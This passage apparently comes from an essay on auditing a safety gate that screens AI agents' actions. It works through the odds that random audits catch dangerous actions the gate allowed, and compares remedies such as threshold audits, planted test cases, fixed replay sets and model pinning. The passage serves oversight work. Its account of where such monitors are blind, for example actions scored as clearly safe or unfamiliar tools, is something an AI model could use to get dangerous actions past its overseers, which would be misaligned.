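A team running a gate has one advantage over a bank, because an engineer can often tell from a blocked command whether it was dangerous. This judgment is still an informed opinion, so to observe actual outcomes, the team could let a small random share of blocked actions run. This is reasonable for overwriting a scratch file, but for a production database the team would need to use a disposable copy.

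Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PinSieve*, show how much the choice of retraining data matters. Their system at Pinterest scores images and text, passes the low scores automatically and sends the rest to reviewers. People label nearly everything that goes to review, but only a sample of what passes. The researchers replayed six months of data, with each model passing the lower-scoring half of the items:

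- Without retraining, the model let through 21.7% of the low-quality items on average.
- With monthly retraining on a representative random sample, it let through 17.7%.
- With a controlled mix of representative, uncertain and recent items, it let through 13.3%.

They also tried retraining on items the model had got wrong. In the final month, this version let through 71.9% of the low-quality items, while passing half of all items at random would have let through about 50%. The items were images rather than agent actions, but a team that retrains its gate mostly on incident reports could make a similar mistake.

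### Why a random audit usually finds nothing

To detect drift in the false negative rate, a team has to look for dangerous actions among those the gate allowed. In the earlier example based on auto mode's error rates, an average of 8.5 dangerous actions were hidden among about 9,900 allowed ones. If the team picks 1,000 of the allowed actions at random and labels them, then

expected number found = 1,000 × 8.5 / 9,918 ≈ 0.86

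chance of finding none ≈ e^(−0.86) ≈ 42%

A clean audit is therefore weak evidence that the gate is working. Suppose the false negative rate has doubled from 17% to 34%, so that about 17 dangerous actions get through:

| The audit finds | Chance if the rate is still 17% | Chance if it has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 18% |
| One | 36% | 31% |
| Two or more | 21% | 51% |

The team learns almost nothing from finding one dangerous action, because that result is nearly as likely either way. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one at the original rate, the team would have to label about 3,500 actions, which takes 58 hours at a minute each. The calculation also holds only if the auditor recognises every dangerous action. An auditor who recognises half of them will find none in 1,000 actions about 65% of the time.

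The actions that the gate stops are far easier to monitor, because there are only about 80 of them in this example and the team can read them all. A sudden rise in that number is a useful warning, as it was for the nurses in Michigan. But the number doesn't change when agents start doing something dangerous that the gate allows.

### Comparing the remedies

A team can choose from several cheaper checks, which detect different changes:

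| Remedy | New kind of action | Higher share of dangerous actions | Same action, new meaning | Judge replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay fixed test cases | No | No | No | Yes |
| Audit near the threshold | Only if it scores near the threshold | Yes | Only if it scores near the threshold | Partly |
| Plant known cases | Only after someone writes one | No | Only after someone writes one | Yes |
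| Pin the model version | No | No | No | Delays it |

Auditing near the threshold finds more dangerous actions with the same number of labels. In auto mode, the actions nearest the threshold are those that stage one flags and stage two releases. By the earlier figures, about 811 in 10,000 actions fall in this group, and on average 5.2 of them are dangerous. If the team labels all 811 and a random 189 of the other allowed actions, it can expect to find 5.3 dangerous actions instead of 0.86.

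The sample is no longer representative, so the team has to weight each action by 1/q, where q is its probability of being in the audit. Each released action counts once, because the team reads them all. Each of the others had about a one in 48 chance of being audited, so a dangerous one counts as about 48. Gao and colleagues estimate their miss rate this way, using a recorded audit probability for every item. Without the correction, the team would estimate about 52 dangerous actions among those allowed, instead of 8.5. The corrected estimate is right on average but unstable, because one dangerous action among the 189 raises it from about 5 to about 53.

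These audits will miss a dangerous action that the gate rates as clearly safe, so the team still needs some random audits. The gate may make this mistake with an unfamiliar tool. The method in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) reserves part of a fixed labelling budget for periodic checks and collects a short burst of extra labels after a surprising result.

**Replaying fixed test cases** shows whether the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes a set of cases with permanent human labels, which the current judge rescores at regular intervals. The cases never change, so a shift in scores larger than chance must come from the judge. If the gate begins blocking twice as many actions, the team can use these scores to tell whether the judge has become stricter or the agents' actions have become riskier.

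A fixed set of test cases can't detect a change in the outside world. SpamAssassin's date rule would have passed a test on email from 2007 even on the morning it failed. The developers could have caught the fault by adding a few ordinary emails with next year's date. A team can test its own rules the same way, by running them with the clock set forward or with a planned server change already in place.

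**Planting known cases** means sending labelled dangerous actions through the live gate and recording its verdicts without running the actions. The team doesn't have to search for rare dangerous actions because it supplies them. If it plants 100, a gate with a 17% false negative rate will miss about 17, and one whose rate has doubled will miss about 34. An alarm set at 26 misses would detect the doubling about 96% of the time and go off by mistake about 1.5% of the time. This is far better than the random audit of 1,000 actions and uses a tenth as many cases. However, someone has to think of the dangers first, and the result applies to real actions only as far as the planted ones resemble them.

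**Pinning the model version** means asking the provider for a specific release of a model instead of whichever one currently has its name. This prevents silent replacement for as long as the provider keeps that release available. That may not be long, given that Anthropic released five versions of Opus between February and September 2026, according to *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*. Meanwhile, the team can run the old and new versions on the same log before switching. Pinning doesn't help with changing actions, and a pinned judge becomes more out of date as tools change. The makers of EPSS, for example, keep releasing retrained versions instead.

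*Confidently Wrong* describes a way to keep a language model out of live decisions. The model drafts rules from legislation, experts test them, and the rules then run as ordinary code. If the provider changes the model, live decisions stay the same, and the experts' tests can catch any difference the next time someone drafts rules. A team could build a gate this way from its written policy, but would still have to check the rules for assumptions that expire, as SpamAssassin's did.
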